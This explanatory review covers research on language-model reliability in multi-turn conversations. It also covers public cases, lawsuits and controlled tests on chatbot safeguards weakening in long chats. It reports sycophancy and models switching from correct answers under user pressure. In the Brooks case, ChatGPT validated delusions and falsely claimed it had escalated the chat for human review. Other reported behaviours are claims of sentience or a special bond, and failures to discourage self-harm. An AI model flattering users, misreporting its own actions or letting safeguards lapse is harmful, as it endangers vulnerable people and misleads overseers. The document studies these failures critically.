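Once a wrong answer is in the conversation, models tend to patch it instead of starting again. The evidence is that their answers grow with each attempt. The first attempt at a program, database query or summary is about as long as the answer to a complete instruction, but the final ones are 20% to 300% longer. Laban and colleagues call this "answer bloat" and attribute it to leftovers from earlier guesses. Correct answers were also longer when the instruction was split across several turns. Correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the instruction was complete, and database queries averaged 129, compared with 113. This suggests that hard problems, which take more attempts and may need longer answers, are not the whole explanation. Models solved fewer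 problems in conversation, presumably the easier ones, so their correct answers should if anything have been shorter.

Material from the middle of a conversation has less influence on the answer. This can be seen in the summary task, where the user supplies new documents in each turn and the model has to cite its sources. After two turns, citations split almost evenly between the first turn's documents (48%) and the second's (49%). After eight turns, 20% went to documents from the last turn, 13% to those from the first, and 8% each to those from the second and third. An even split would give each turn about 12%, so models mainly favored the newest documents and cited the first turn's at close to an even share. The imbalance was smaller in more capable models.

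Models also tend to score lower in conversations where their replies are longer. Laban and colleagues sorted each model's ten runs of an instruction by average reply length. Over all tasks, the two runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 points, and the two with the longest averaged 35.6. The drop was largest on Python functions, from 55.3 to 42.5, but scores on tool calls rose from 41.5 to 50.8. They suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as if the user had stated them. Difficulty can't explain the difference, because the comparison is between runs of the same instruction, but failure could partly cause the longer replies. Answers grow from one attempt to the next, and success ends a conversation early, so failed conversations contain more of the long late replies.

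All four patterns were found by sorting finished conversations, which can't show that a behaviour caused the failure. Testing for causation requires changing the earlier replies and checking whether the final answer changes.

### Removing the earlier replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 103 sharded maths problems. In one condition, the model read the whole conversation. In the other, it read all the user's messages, but a short placeholder replaced each of its own replies, and a system prompt explained the placeholders. Accuracy partly recovered when the replies were removed.

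In one of their examples, an error passes from turn to turn. John can use 80% of an 80-foot tree. He cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes five planks from each and sells the planks for $1.20 apiece, earning $96. When Qwen3-4B had been given only the height, it assumed that the tree was a cylinder ten inches across. The assumption was harmless because the width cancels out of the calculation. But the model calculated the volume as 44.2 cubic feet instead of about 43.6, and every later reply built on that figure, leading to a final answer of 81.5 planks and $97.80. When placeholders replaced its earlier replies, the model worked from the tree's height and got $96.

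GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, made a mistake more like the one about Andrew's pastries. The user said that four students drank 1.5 quarts of tea each and, a turn later, that 16 students drank two quarts each. GPT-5.2 replaced the first group with the second instead of adding them. With placeholders, it counted both groups.

Results from real conversations are more mixed. Huang and colleagues took 350 chats of five to ten turns from two public collections, had the four models answer the users' messages again, and used GPT-5 to judge which of two replies was better. Replacing each past reply with a one-sentence summary kept quality about the same or improved it for three of the four models. Removing the replies entirely lowered quality for some models, including GPT-5.2. This makes sense because, although about 36% of the users' later messages were self-contained requests, others referred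 directly to a past reply. For example, one user who had asked for references wrote only that the second one wasn't working.

Even so, errors did carry over in these chats. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, flagged 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies for repeating something harmful from an earlier reply, such as a false fact, faulty code or a misreading of the request. In one case, GPT-5.2 wrote code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data. The user then asked for a different method, t-SNE, and the new code kept a setting that doesn't work with t-SNE.

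Feedback from the user doesn't always help the model recover. In another of the chats, a user told GPT-4 that its program returned between five and seven items instead of ten. The next three versions returned two, eight and two. GPT-4 changed the same few lines each time, but the fault was in a function it never examined. The user gave up and asked for a summary to paste into a new chat.

Huang and colleagues tested whether any long text would have the same effect. They took 96 of the replies with carried-over errors, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no carried-over errors in the new replies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error counts as carried over only if it comes from an earlier reply, and removing those replies left almost nothing to carry over. The test also didn't measure whether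 the new replies were any better.

### Editing the earlier replies

Li and colleagues' experiment with the word "Acknowledged" is a broader test because it covers all six sharded tasks. The average gain of 0.027 combines large effects in both directions. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the replacement corrected 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. The net gain was only 108 correct answers out of 1,924, or 5.6 percentage points, because there were more than twice as many successes to lose as failures to correct. Four models gained on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149.

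A second try alone doesn't explain the gain from the "Acknowledged" version, at least for Qwen3-14B and for conversations already known to have failed. Li and colleagues took 40 such conversations and had the model write the final answer again with its history unchanged. The "Acknowledged" version scored 0.358 higher than this plain retry.

Deleting the earlier replies recovers about 15% of the multi-turn loss. The five models lost 0.186 on average between complete and sharded instructions, and deleting the replies gained back 0.027. But deletion removes whatever was useful in a reply along with its errors, so the bad replies probably cause more than 15% of the loss.

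Li and colleagues then tested how individual replies affected the score. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction. In each conversation, they replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", one at a time, and had the model write all its later replies again after each replacement. At least one edit raised the score in 63.7% of the conversations. On right-or-wrong tasks, a single edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations.

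These percentages overstate how often a single edit helps, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. Of the individual edits, 31.5% helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. Li and colleagues again ran a control with 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, in which the model rewrote the same later replies without the edit. The edits gave an average gain of 0.085 over this control, but not reliably, since 57 of the 219 did better, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference.

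The idea that one early mistake ruins the rest of a conversation fits some conversations but not most. Editing early replies helped only slightly more than editing later ones (the correlation between a reply's position and the effect of editing it was −0.14). In two thirds of the conversations that a single edit could improve, several different edits worked. In over a third of all the conversations, no single edit helped.

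Li and colleagues also examined what an edit changes inside Qwen3-14B. At each of its 40 layers, the model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers. They compared the vectors at later user messages before and after an edit, using

$$d = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{original}}, h_{\text{edited}}),$$

which is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Within the same conversation, edits that raised the score moved these vectors further than edits that changed nothing. The difference was tiny, about 0.003. To find out whether the movement caused the improvement, the researchers put the original vectors back at single layers during the table-caption task and checked whether the benefit disappeared. The results were inconclusive. The amount of attention the model gave to a reply, a measure of how strongly one part of the text feeds into the processing of another, didn't predict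 whether editing that reply would help. So the edits do affect how the model processes later messages, but nobody has yet identified a mechanism that works the same way across tasks.

### Why tool calls improve and code gets worse

Replacing every earlier reply helped tool calls the most, improving them by 0.223 on average and in all five models. Python functions got worse by 0.133 on average and in four of the five models. Li and colleagues report this difference without explaining it, but the way Laban and colleagues built the tasks suggests a reason.

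In a tool-call task, the model can write the answer without its earlier replies, because the system prompt lists the available tools and the user's messages supply the details. Most of those replies are also premature, since models usually attempt this task from the first turn. In one example, the user asks for a 35-minute playlist, then for Taylor Swift, then for Maroon 5, and only afterwards gives 20 minutes to one and 15 to the other. A model that calls the music player before learning this split has to guess it. Deleting that call loses nothing useful and removes a wrong example that the model might copy.

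A programming conversation is different because an earlier reply may contain a nearly finished program that the user's later messages refine. Without that reply, the model has to rebuild the program from scattered remarks. Some earlier replies are also questions, and the user's next message may make sense only as an answer. If the model asked whether an account starts at zero and the user said yes, replacing that question with "Acknowledged" removes what the "yes" refers to.

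The real chats fit this explanation, since Huang and colleagues found that earlier replies helped most with follow-up requests and made little difference to new ones. Losing the draft program probably matters more than losing the questions, because models also ask questions in maths conversations, where scores changed much less. All of this is inference. A direct test would keep the latest program and delete everything else the model had written.

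### Pressure from the user

In the sharded conversations, the user only adds true information. Real users also suggest wrong answers, which can lead a model to abandon a correct one. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this on 17 models with multiple-choice medical questions. The model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. In each later turn, the user proposed another wrong answer and asked whether the model would like to stick or switch. The score after $T$ turns is the share of questions on which the model has chosen correctly every time:

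$$\text{score}_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} c_{q1}\,c_{q2}\cdots c_{qT}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $c_{qt}$ is 1 if the model chooses the correct answer to question $q$ at turn $t$ and 0 otherwise. A single switch therefore reduces the product to zero.

In a second test, the researchers removed the correct answer, so that the model should choose "none of the above" and keep to it. In a third, the model had already chosen "none of the above", and the user then suggested either a correct or a wrong answer. These are the results, in percent, for difficult real cases from a medical journal:

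| Model | Correct, all options at once | Correct after all suggestions | Kept "none of the above" | Accepted a wrong suggestion | Accepted a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 | 19.2 | 53.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.3 | 60.2 | 19.2 | 46.9 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 59.7 | 93.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
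| Mean of 17 models | 52.5 | 38.9 | 19.8 | 47.7 | 70.6 |

Guo and colleagues call the fall from the first column to the second a "conversation tax". The average fall of 13.5 points is somewhat misleading, because three Qwen 3 models account for 58% of the total. Without them, the average is about 7 points. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points, but it did much worse when no option was correct, keeping to "none of the above" in only about half the cases.

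Some of the drop in accuracy may not come from pressure. Suppose a model picks the correct answer from a pair 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will get three pairs in a row right only 0.9³ = 73% of the time, even if each pair arrives in a fresh chat. To isolate the effect of the conversation, the researchers would have to compare the sequence with pairs presented in separate chats.

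Guo and colleagues also describe "blind switching", in which a model accepts correct and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. This description fits Qwen 3 32B but overstates the problem for most of the others, since the average model accepted correct suggestions 23 points more often than wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted almost every correct suggestion but also more than half of the wrong ones, so its agreement is weak evidence that a suggestion is correct.

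For stronger pressure over more turns, there is Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*. They took questions that nine models had answered correctly and challenged each answer up to eight times, for instance with rudeness, emotional appeals or claims that experts disagreed. They analysed the results with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here "death" is the first wrong answer. If $h(u)$ is the chance of a first wrong answer in turn $u$, given that all the earlier ones were correct, then the chance of still being correct after turn $t$ is

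$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr).$$

A constant risk of 5% per turn, for example, would leave 66% of the answers intact after eight turns. In the data, the risk rose sharply when a user message differed greatly in meaning from the one before it. But the risk was lower when the messages had changed more in total over the conversation. The researchers suggest that models adapt to shifting conversations. Selection could also explain this, because much change can accumulate only in conversations where the model has already kept its answer through several challenges.

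In sharded conversations, models stick to their own wrong answers, but under pressure they abandon correct ones. Training a model to discard its earlier answers more readily might therefore help with the first problem and make the second worse.

### Is the text simply too long?

Conversation length doesn't account for most of the loss here, although padding a question with irrelevant text can lower accuracy. Five of the six sharded tasks typically fit within 8,000 tokens, and GPT-4o already became much less reliable when an instruction was split across two messages.

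Adding text can even help. When Laban and colleagues had the user repeat all the earlier details in every message, the conversations became longer, yet GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3. In the length-matched control of Li and colleagues, long and short replacements helped about equally, which is also evidence against length as the explanation. The match was approximate because they counted words separated by spaces, so the number of tokens could still differ considerably.

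Length may play a larger part in the summary task, which runs to nearly 20,000 tokens. Models also neglect the middle of a single long message, so their neglect of middle turns could be the same weakness. The tests are also too short to rule out that length does more harm in conversations of hundreds of messages.

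## What did developers say in 2025 about safeguards in long chats?

In 2025, much of what the public knew about safeguard failures in long chats came from AI companies, court filings and users who shared their transcripts. Anyone with access to a model can measure how often it gets maths problems wrong, but safeguard failures are rarer and more likely to stay private.

### OpenAI's statement of 26 August

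In its post on how ChatGPT treats people in distress, OpenAI named long conversations as one of two weaknesses in its safeguards. The company said that the safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point someone to a crisis line when they first mention thinking of suicide, but after many messages over a long period, it might eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards. A spokesperson repeated the point the next day in nearly the same words, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

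The crisis-line referral is a trained behaviour. OpenAI says it built the referral into the model, so no separate program adds the phone number. This case is therefore a fair example of the trained layer failing.

The second weakness was the classifiers' habit of underrating severe content. OpenAI did not connect this problem with length. The two weaknesses still combine, because an unsafe reply reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it. If $w$ is the chance that the model writes an unsafe reply and $m$ is the chance that the classifier misses one, then

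$$P(\text{unsafe reply reaches the user}) = w \times m.$$

In an invented example, a model writes an unsafe reply once in 1,000 times early in a chat and once in 100 times late in it, while the classifier always misses one in ten unsafe replies. The risk per reply rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A user would see the same rise if the model's rate stayed at 1 in 1,000 and the classifier stopped working. OpenAI planned to fix the classifiers by adjusting their thresholds, the scores above which the system blocks a reply. A stricter threshold would lower $m$, the share of unsafe replies the classifier misses, at any chat length. It would probably also block more harmless replies, and it would not change $w$, the rate at which the model writes unsafe replies.

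OpenAI didn't say how often safeguards fail in long chats, so a reader can't tell whether it happens in one in ten or one in a million. The post's only figure on mental health emergencies is that GPT-5 reduced "non-ideal" replies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. That could mean a fall from 40% to 30% or from 0.4% to 0.3%, and OpenAI didn't break the figure down by conversation length. The company published more safety figures in October 2025, but Georgetown Law (2025) criticised it for not describing in detail how it had identified problematic exchanges.

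OpenAI also did not say how long a chat can run before its safeguards become less reliable. "Many messages over a long period of time" could describe 500 messages in a day or five a day for three months. With 500 messages in a day, most of the chat might still be in the model's context when it replies. Over three months, the user may have opened dozens of separate chats, each with its own context.

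The company gave no cause either. The model's parameters stay fixed during a chat, so "degrade" can't mean that its safety training wears off. The cause has to lie in the text the model reads. Users may also change what they ask. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for weeks may make requests they would never have made on the first day, or make them more indirectly. An unsafe answer to a harder request is a failure, but it doesn't show that the model would now fail the easier one. Separating the effect of a long conversation from the effect of harder requests requires controlled tests that put the same request at different points in a conversation.

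OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem exists, because the company can see far more ChatGPT conversations than any outsider and had little to gain by inventing a fault in its own product. But the statement gives almost no indication of how big the problem is.

### The Raine lawsuit

On the day of the post, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The post doesn't name the family and can't be read as an account of the Raine case. In it, OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and said it had planned to publish more after its next major update.

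The Raines allege that their son first told ChatGPT about mental health concerns in November 2024 and about suicidal thoughts in January 2025. He was using GPT-4o with a paid subscription. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the complaint alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods. The family also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents how he felt. OpenAI first responded by expressing sympathy and saying it was reviewing the filing.

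This appears to fit OpenAI's description of safeguards that weaken over many messages, but the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and did not end them, because the company put continued engagement and session length ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government reports another allegation from the case, that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

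These explanations predict different things about the company's records, which the two sides could in principle check.

| Explanation | Proposed by | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training weakened as the chat grew | OpenAI, about long chats in general | Safe replies early on, unsafe replies to similar requests later |
| Classifiers underestimated the severity | OpenAI, about blocking in general | Low severity scores on messages that a person would judge grave |
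| The system detected the danger and carried on | The Raine family, about this case | High severity scores and no intervention |

More than one of these explanations could be true. A model's training might fail while a classifier correctly flags the conversation, but the flag triggers no action. The conversation's length would then have contributed to the unsafe replies, and a product decision would explain why the conversation continued.

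The model may matter too. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, said his team tested several chatbots and found the problem was worse with GPT-4o, and worse still in the paid version, according to Gizmodo. This is weak evidence because it comes from one side of a lawsuit, without a published method. If the finding is correct, something about that model or subscription made the failure more likely, and a long chat was not enough by itself to produce it.

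In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate the case with others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covers twelve suits, and the judge paused them all until a coordination judge took over. OpenAI supported the petition, while Adam's father and the plaintiff in another of the suits opposed it. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits concerns a death in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's post.

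A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. Under strict product liability, plaintiffs generally have to show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. If ChatGPT is a product, the families could argue that a safeguard that fails with heavy use is a design defect. If it is a service, they would have to rely more on negligence, and what OpenAI knew and when would matter more. The company wrote in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" about the weakness in long chats, but gave no dates. In December 2026, it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible at all, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

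The lawyers who asked for coordination did make conversation length part of their case. The design faults they allege include "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement", a memory that stores intimate details, and a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's emotions. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking. This is a claim about why conversations become long, and it could be true even if the safeguards worked equally well at every length.

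### Allan Brooks's million words

The case of another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, is far better documented because he shared his full transcripts. Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, was 47 and had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over roughly three weeks talking to ChatGPT, an average of some 14 hours a day (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He came to believe that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the safety of the world depended on him.

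The exchange is a typical delusional spiral, in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for nearly four years, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

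Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, so the model wrote over 90% of the text. At four tokens to every three words, the total is about 1.45 million tokens, which is too long even for the million-token context window that Anthropic lists for its current models. So no single reply can have been based on the full text. ChatGPT also stores memories about its users, which could have preserved some of the shared story after the original text dropped out of the context window. It is unclear how much they did so in this case.

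Brooks eventually broke free with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini may have identified the problem because it hadn't taken part in the previous three weeks of conversation, or because it is a different model with different training. Giving the same question to GPT-4o in a new chat, with memory turned off, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### What OpenAI's classifiers flagged

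In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released classifiers for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. Among other things, they measure how far a model validates a user's feelings. Adler later ran some of them on Brooks's chats. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

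If Adler drew the sample at random, the 85% would have a margin of error of only about five points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether 85% is unusual. A chatbot might harmlessly agree with its user in most messages of an ordinary chat about cooking, so judging the figure would require the rate for ordinary conversations with the same model.

The figures also don't show that anything got worse as the chats got longer. A rate of 85% over a whole sample could mean that agreement rose from 60% to nearly 100%, which would support the idea that safeguards weaken. It could also have been 85% from the first day, which would suggest that the model was too agreeable from the start. There is some reason to suspect the latter. Nolan reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, attributed part of the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with and flatter its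 user. OpenAI's August post also gives an example that needs no long history, in which a user says enthusiastically that they can drive around the clock because they realised they were invincible after two nights without sleep. OpenAI said that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

A long chat can do more harm than a short one even when the model's behaviour is constant, because length can also affect the user. Someone who is told once that they are a genius may laugh it off, but Brooks read it for three weeks. Transcripts of real conversations mix the effects of length on the user and on the model.

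The classifiers show that excessive validation could be detected automatically. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could spot it, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It is unclear whether the company was running them on live chats at the time. Zeff notes that OpenAI had called the project a first step and had not committed to using the tools in practice. Futurism writes that OpenAI either wasn't using them or hadn't said that it was.

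These tools do a different job from the classifiers in OpenAI's August post, which block replies that break safety rules. Telling a man that his mathematics is revolutionary doesn't break a rule about self-harm. A blocking classifier could judge every one of those replies correctly and still fail to stop the spiral, because the harm builds up gradually. Catching it would require a system that counts flags across many messages and responds when there are too many.

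### False reports and missed complaints

When Brooks realised that he had been misled, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". A few hours later, it said that it had submitted several critical flags and the conversation was marked for human review. These claims were false. Adler knew OpenAI's systems well but still found the claims convincing enough to ask the company about them. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat.

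This may have had nothing to do with the chat's length. A model can invent abilities in its first reply, and Adler's remedies would apply to chats of any length. He recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of the product's features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. But the consequences are probably worse at the end of a long spiral, when a distressed user may rely on the chatbot to report itself and so delay seeking help elsewhere.

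Human review was the last layer that might have caught the failure, but it didn't when Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm and offered his transcripts. After an automated screening message, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about how chatbots make mistakes. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and still received no sign that anyone had engaged with the details.

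In reply to Adler's findings, OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions. In 2026, OpenAI announced further changes meant to recognise risk that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

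Adler also recommends nudging users to start new chats more often. This should help with delusions, because a new chat removes the accumulated story from the model's context, apart from anything that memory features bring back. But if someone is at risk of suicide, a new chat can remove the warning signs too. OpenAI said in August that it was researching how to make the model respond appropriately when a person expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. Ideally, the model would lose the delusional story but keep the warning signs, which is harder than keeping or deleting the whole history.

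Cases like this can't show how common the problem is. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported delusional spirals after lengthy conversations, at least three of them with ChatGPT. These cases reached the press or researchers because something had gone wrong. Long conversations that end well are rarely reported, and many spirals presumably go unreported too. The known cases also don't all follow the pattern of safeguards that start strong and fade. Nolan describes a man with serious mental illness whose delusions and anger ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage. Its safety measures activated only later, when it urged him to seek help.

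### Anthropic's explanation

Before OpenAI commented on long chats that summer, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, had discussed them with The New York Times for its investigation of the Brooks case. She said that in long conversations chatbots can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course, according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025).

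In OpenAI's example, the model follows a rule at first and later breaks it. Askell instead describes a failure of judgment, in which each reply may seem reasonable given the one before it while the conversation as a whole has become absurd. A model could fail in this way without breaking a specific rule, which seems closer to what happened to Brooks.

Askell said that Anthropic was working on getting Claude to question the theories people bring to it, and to voice concern when a user's mood changes or their ideas turn grandiose. The company had introduced a new system for this. Claude could question theories from the first message, before a spiral begins. Detecting a mood shift is harder because the model has to compare the user's present state with an earlier one, and the earlier text must still be in its context. Like OpenAI's statement, these remarks included no figures, so they don't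 show how often Claude fails or how much the changes helped.

### What officials have pursued

In August 2025, Gizmodo described official action that was mostly about what chatbots say and claim to be. The Texas attorney general's office was investigating Meta over chatbots that allegedly posed as mental health professionals. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into a report that Meta allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" chats with children. Both problems can occur in a single message. Edelson said the Raines' lawyers were also talking to state officials about oversight.

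Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general filed suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one argument than to eight independent judgments. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They list the encouragement of paranoia and delusions among the harms, and cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to increase engagement and make users dependent.

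The charge about engagement is the most closely related to conversation length, but like the private plaintiffs' version, it concerns why people keep chatting. A court could order OpenAI to stop encouraging long sessions without requiring its safeguards to work in the long sessions that still occur. The charge about misleading safety claims could concern the safeguards more directly. OpenAI might cite its August 2025 post as proof that it told the public about the weakness. The states might reply that a post on a company website is a poor warning for parents, and that if OpenAI made broader assurances of safety after that date, it did so knowing its safeguards were less reliable in long chats.

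## Do safeguards weaken with length in controlled tests?

Researchers can separate the effect of a long chat from that of harder requests by keeping the user's latest messages fixed and changing only how much of the earlier conversation the model reads. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. When replying to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies when it read up to 20 messages, and in 41.1% when it also read the 350 messages before those.

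The abstract doesn't name the model behind these figures, but it must be GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The researchers plot the effect of length only for GPT-5.4, which discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of its replies in the main test and did not in the other 30.0%.

The main test found no reply in which GPT-5.4 encouraged self-harm; the failures were replies that did not discourage it. The failure rate covers every reply in an excerpt, including replies to messages that may have moved on to another subject, so 30.0% is not the share of suicidal messages that GPT-5.4 mishandled. The increase is more informative than the level because the scoring rule is the same at both lengths.

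### The same messages with more history

DelusionEval is a replay test that uses 589 excerpts from real chatbot transcripts. Each excerpt has up to 20 messages, in which the original chatbot showed at least one of 16 behaviours. The tested model replies to each user message in turn, but the conversation history it reads contains the original chatbot's replies, not its own. Another model, GPT-5.1, judges whether each reply shows the behaviour in question.

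To test length, the researchers put back up to 400 of the messages directly before the excerpt. They had favoured excerpts that make sense on their own, so the short version shouldn't be hard to follow.

A longer history usually contains more bad replies from the original chatbot, and GPT-5.4 might simply copy those. To control for this, the researchers fitted the equation

$$y = \alpha + \beta_d\,\frac{N}{100} + \beta_p\,\frac{p}{0.1} + \varepsilon.$$

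Here $y$ is 1 if the reply shows a given behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, $N$ is the number of added messages, and $p$ is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. The term $\alpha$ is the baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. The quantity of interest is $\beta_d$, the change in the behaviour's rate for every 100 added messages when $p$ stays the same. For example, if the chatbot flirted in 30% of its replies in two histories, one 100 messages longer than the other, $\beta_d$ is the predicted difference in the chance that it flirts in its next reply.

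| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Rate in the main test | Change per 100 added messages |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic interest, friendship or a claimed special bond | 11.1% | about +6 points |
| Support for delusions, including claims to be sentient | 15.6% | about +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | 63.2% | about −4 points |
| Flattery and other sycophancy | about 21% | no clear effect |
| Helping with self-harm or violence | 0.4% | no clear effect |

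The effect on relationship behaviour is large relative to its starting rate, which would roughly double over 200 added messages if the effect stayed linear. The lack of a detected effect on helping with harm is only weakly reassuring, because GPT-5.4 gave such help so rarely that a small change would be hard to detect.

The control also counts only the chatbot's earlier replies, and only one behaviour at a time, so it would miss any effect of the user's messages becoming more delusional, or of earlier flattery making later support for a delusion more likely. All the added text comes from the same troubled conversation. To isolate length, the researchers would have needed a comparison with 350 messages about something harmless, such as gardening.

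The 41.1% failure rate can only come from excerpts with at least 350 messages before them, so the two rates being compared come from different sets of excerpts. Excerpts from late in very long conversations may simply be harder. Moore and colleagues avoid this problem by also plotting results for a fixed set of excerpts, but only for delusions and for discouraging violence, not for self-harm. The self-harm test also began with only 40 excerpts from six people. The 11-point increase is therefore a rough figure.

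### Where the conversations came from

The excerpts come from chat logs that Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected from 19 people for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others shared their chats through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. Allan Brooks helped put the researchers in touch with participants.

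The collection has 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The median conversation has 14 messages, while the mean is 82, so a minority of very long conversations contain much of the text. Any test that needs hundreds of earlier messages can only use those long conversations.

In the transcripts, when either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. The researchers suggest that safeguards in these areas may degrade over many turns, but they note that such messages could either cause heavy use or result from it. A user who is already attached to a chatbot will probably be more likely to talk about love and to have longer conversations.

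Users in the collection also expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The original chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. These rates combine early and late messages, and they don't apply to ordinary users because everyone in the collection had reported being harmed.

### One transcript, five models

Nicholls and colleagues compared more models on a single conversation. A researcher produced it in September 2025 by chatting with GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Five models then replied to the same twelve messages from Lee after reading none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. In one message, Lee wants support for stopping his psychiatric medication, and in another he proposes hiding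 his beliefs from his psychiatrist.

Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several behaviours. The risk score is the average of four of them:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{validation} + \text{elaboration} + \text{advice} + \text{misrepresentation}}{4}.$$

Validation means accepting the delusion as true, and elaboration means adding to it. Advice means giving guidance on acting on the delusion, and misrepresentation means making misleading claims about the AI, such as that it is conscious. The safety score averages the scores for four other behaviours: challenging the delusion, showing concern, suggesting outside help and calming the conversation down.

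| Model | Mean risk | Mean safety | Risk with more history | Safety with more history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Rises from 0.77 to 2.12 | Falls from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Rises from 0.90 to 2.08 | No clear change |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change | No clear change |
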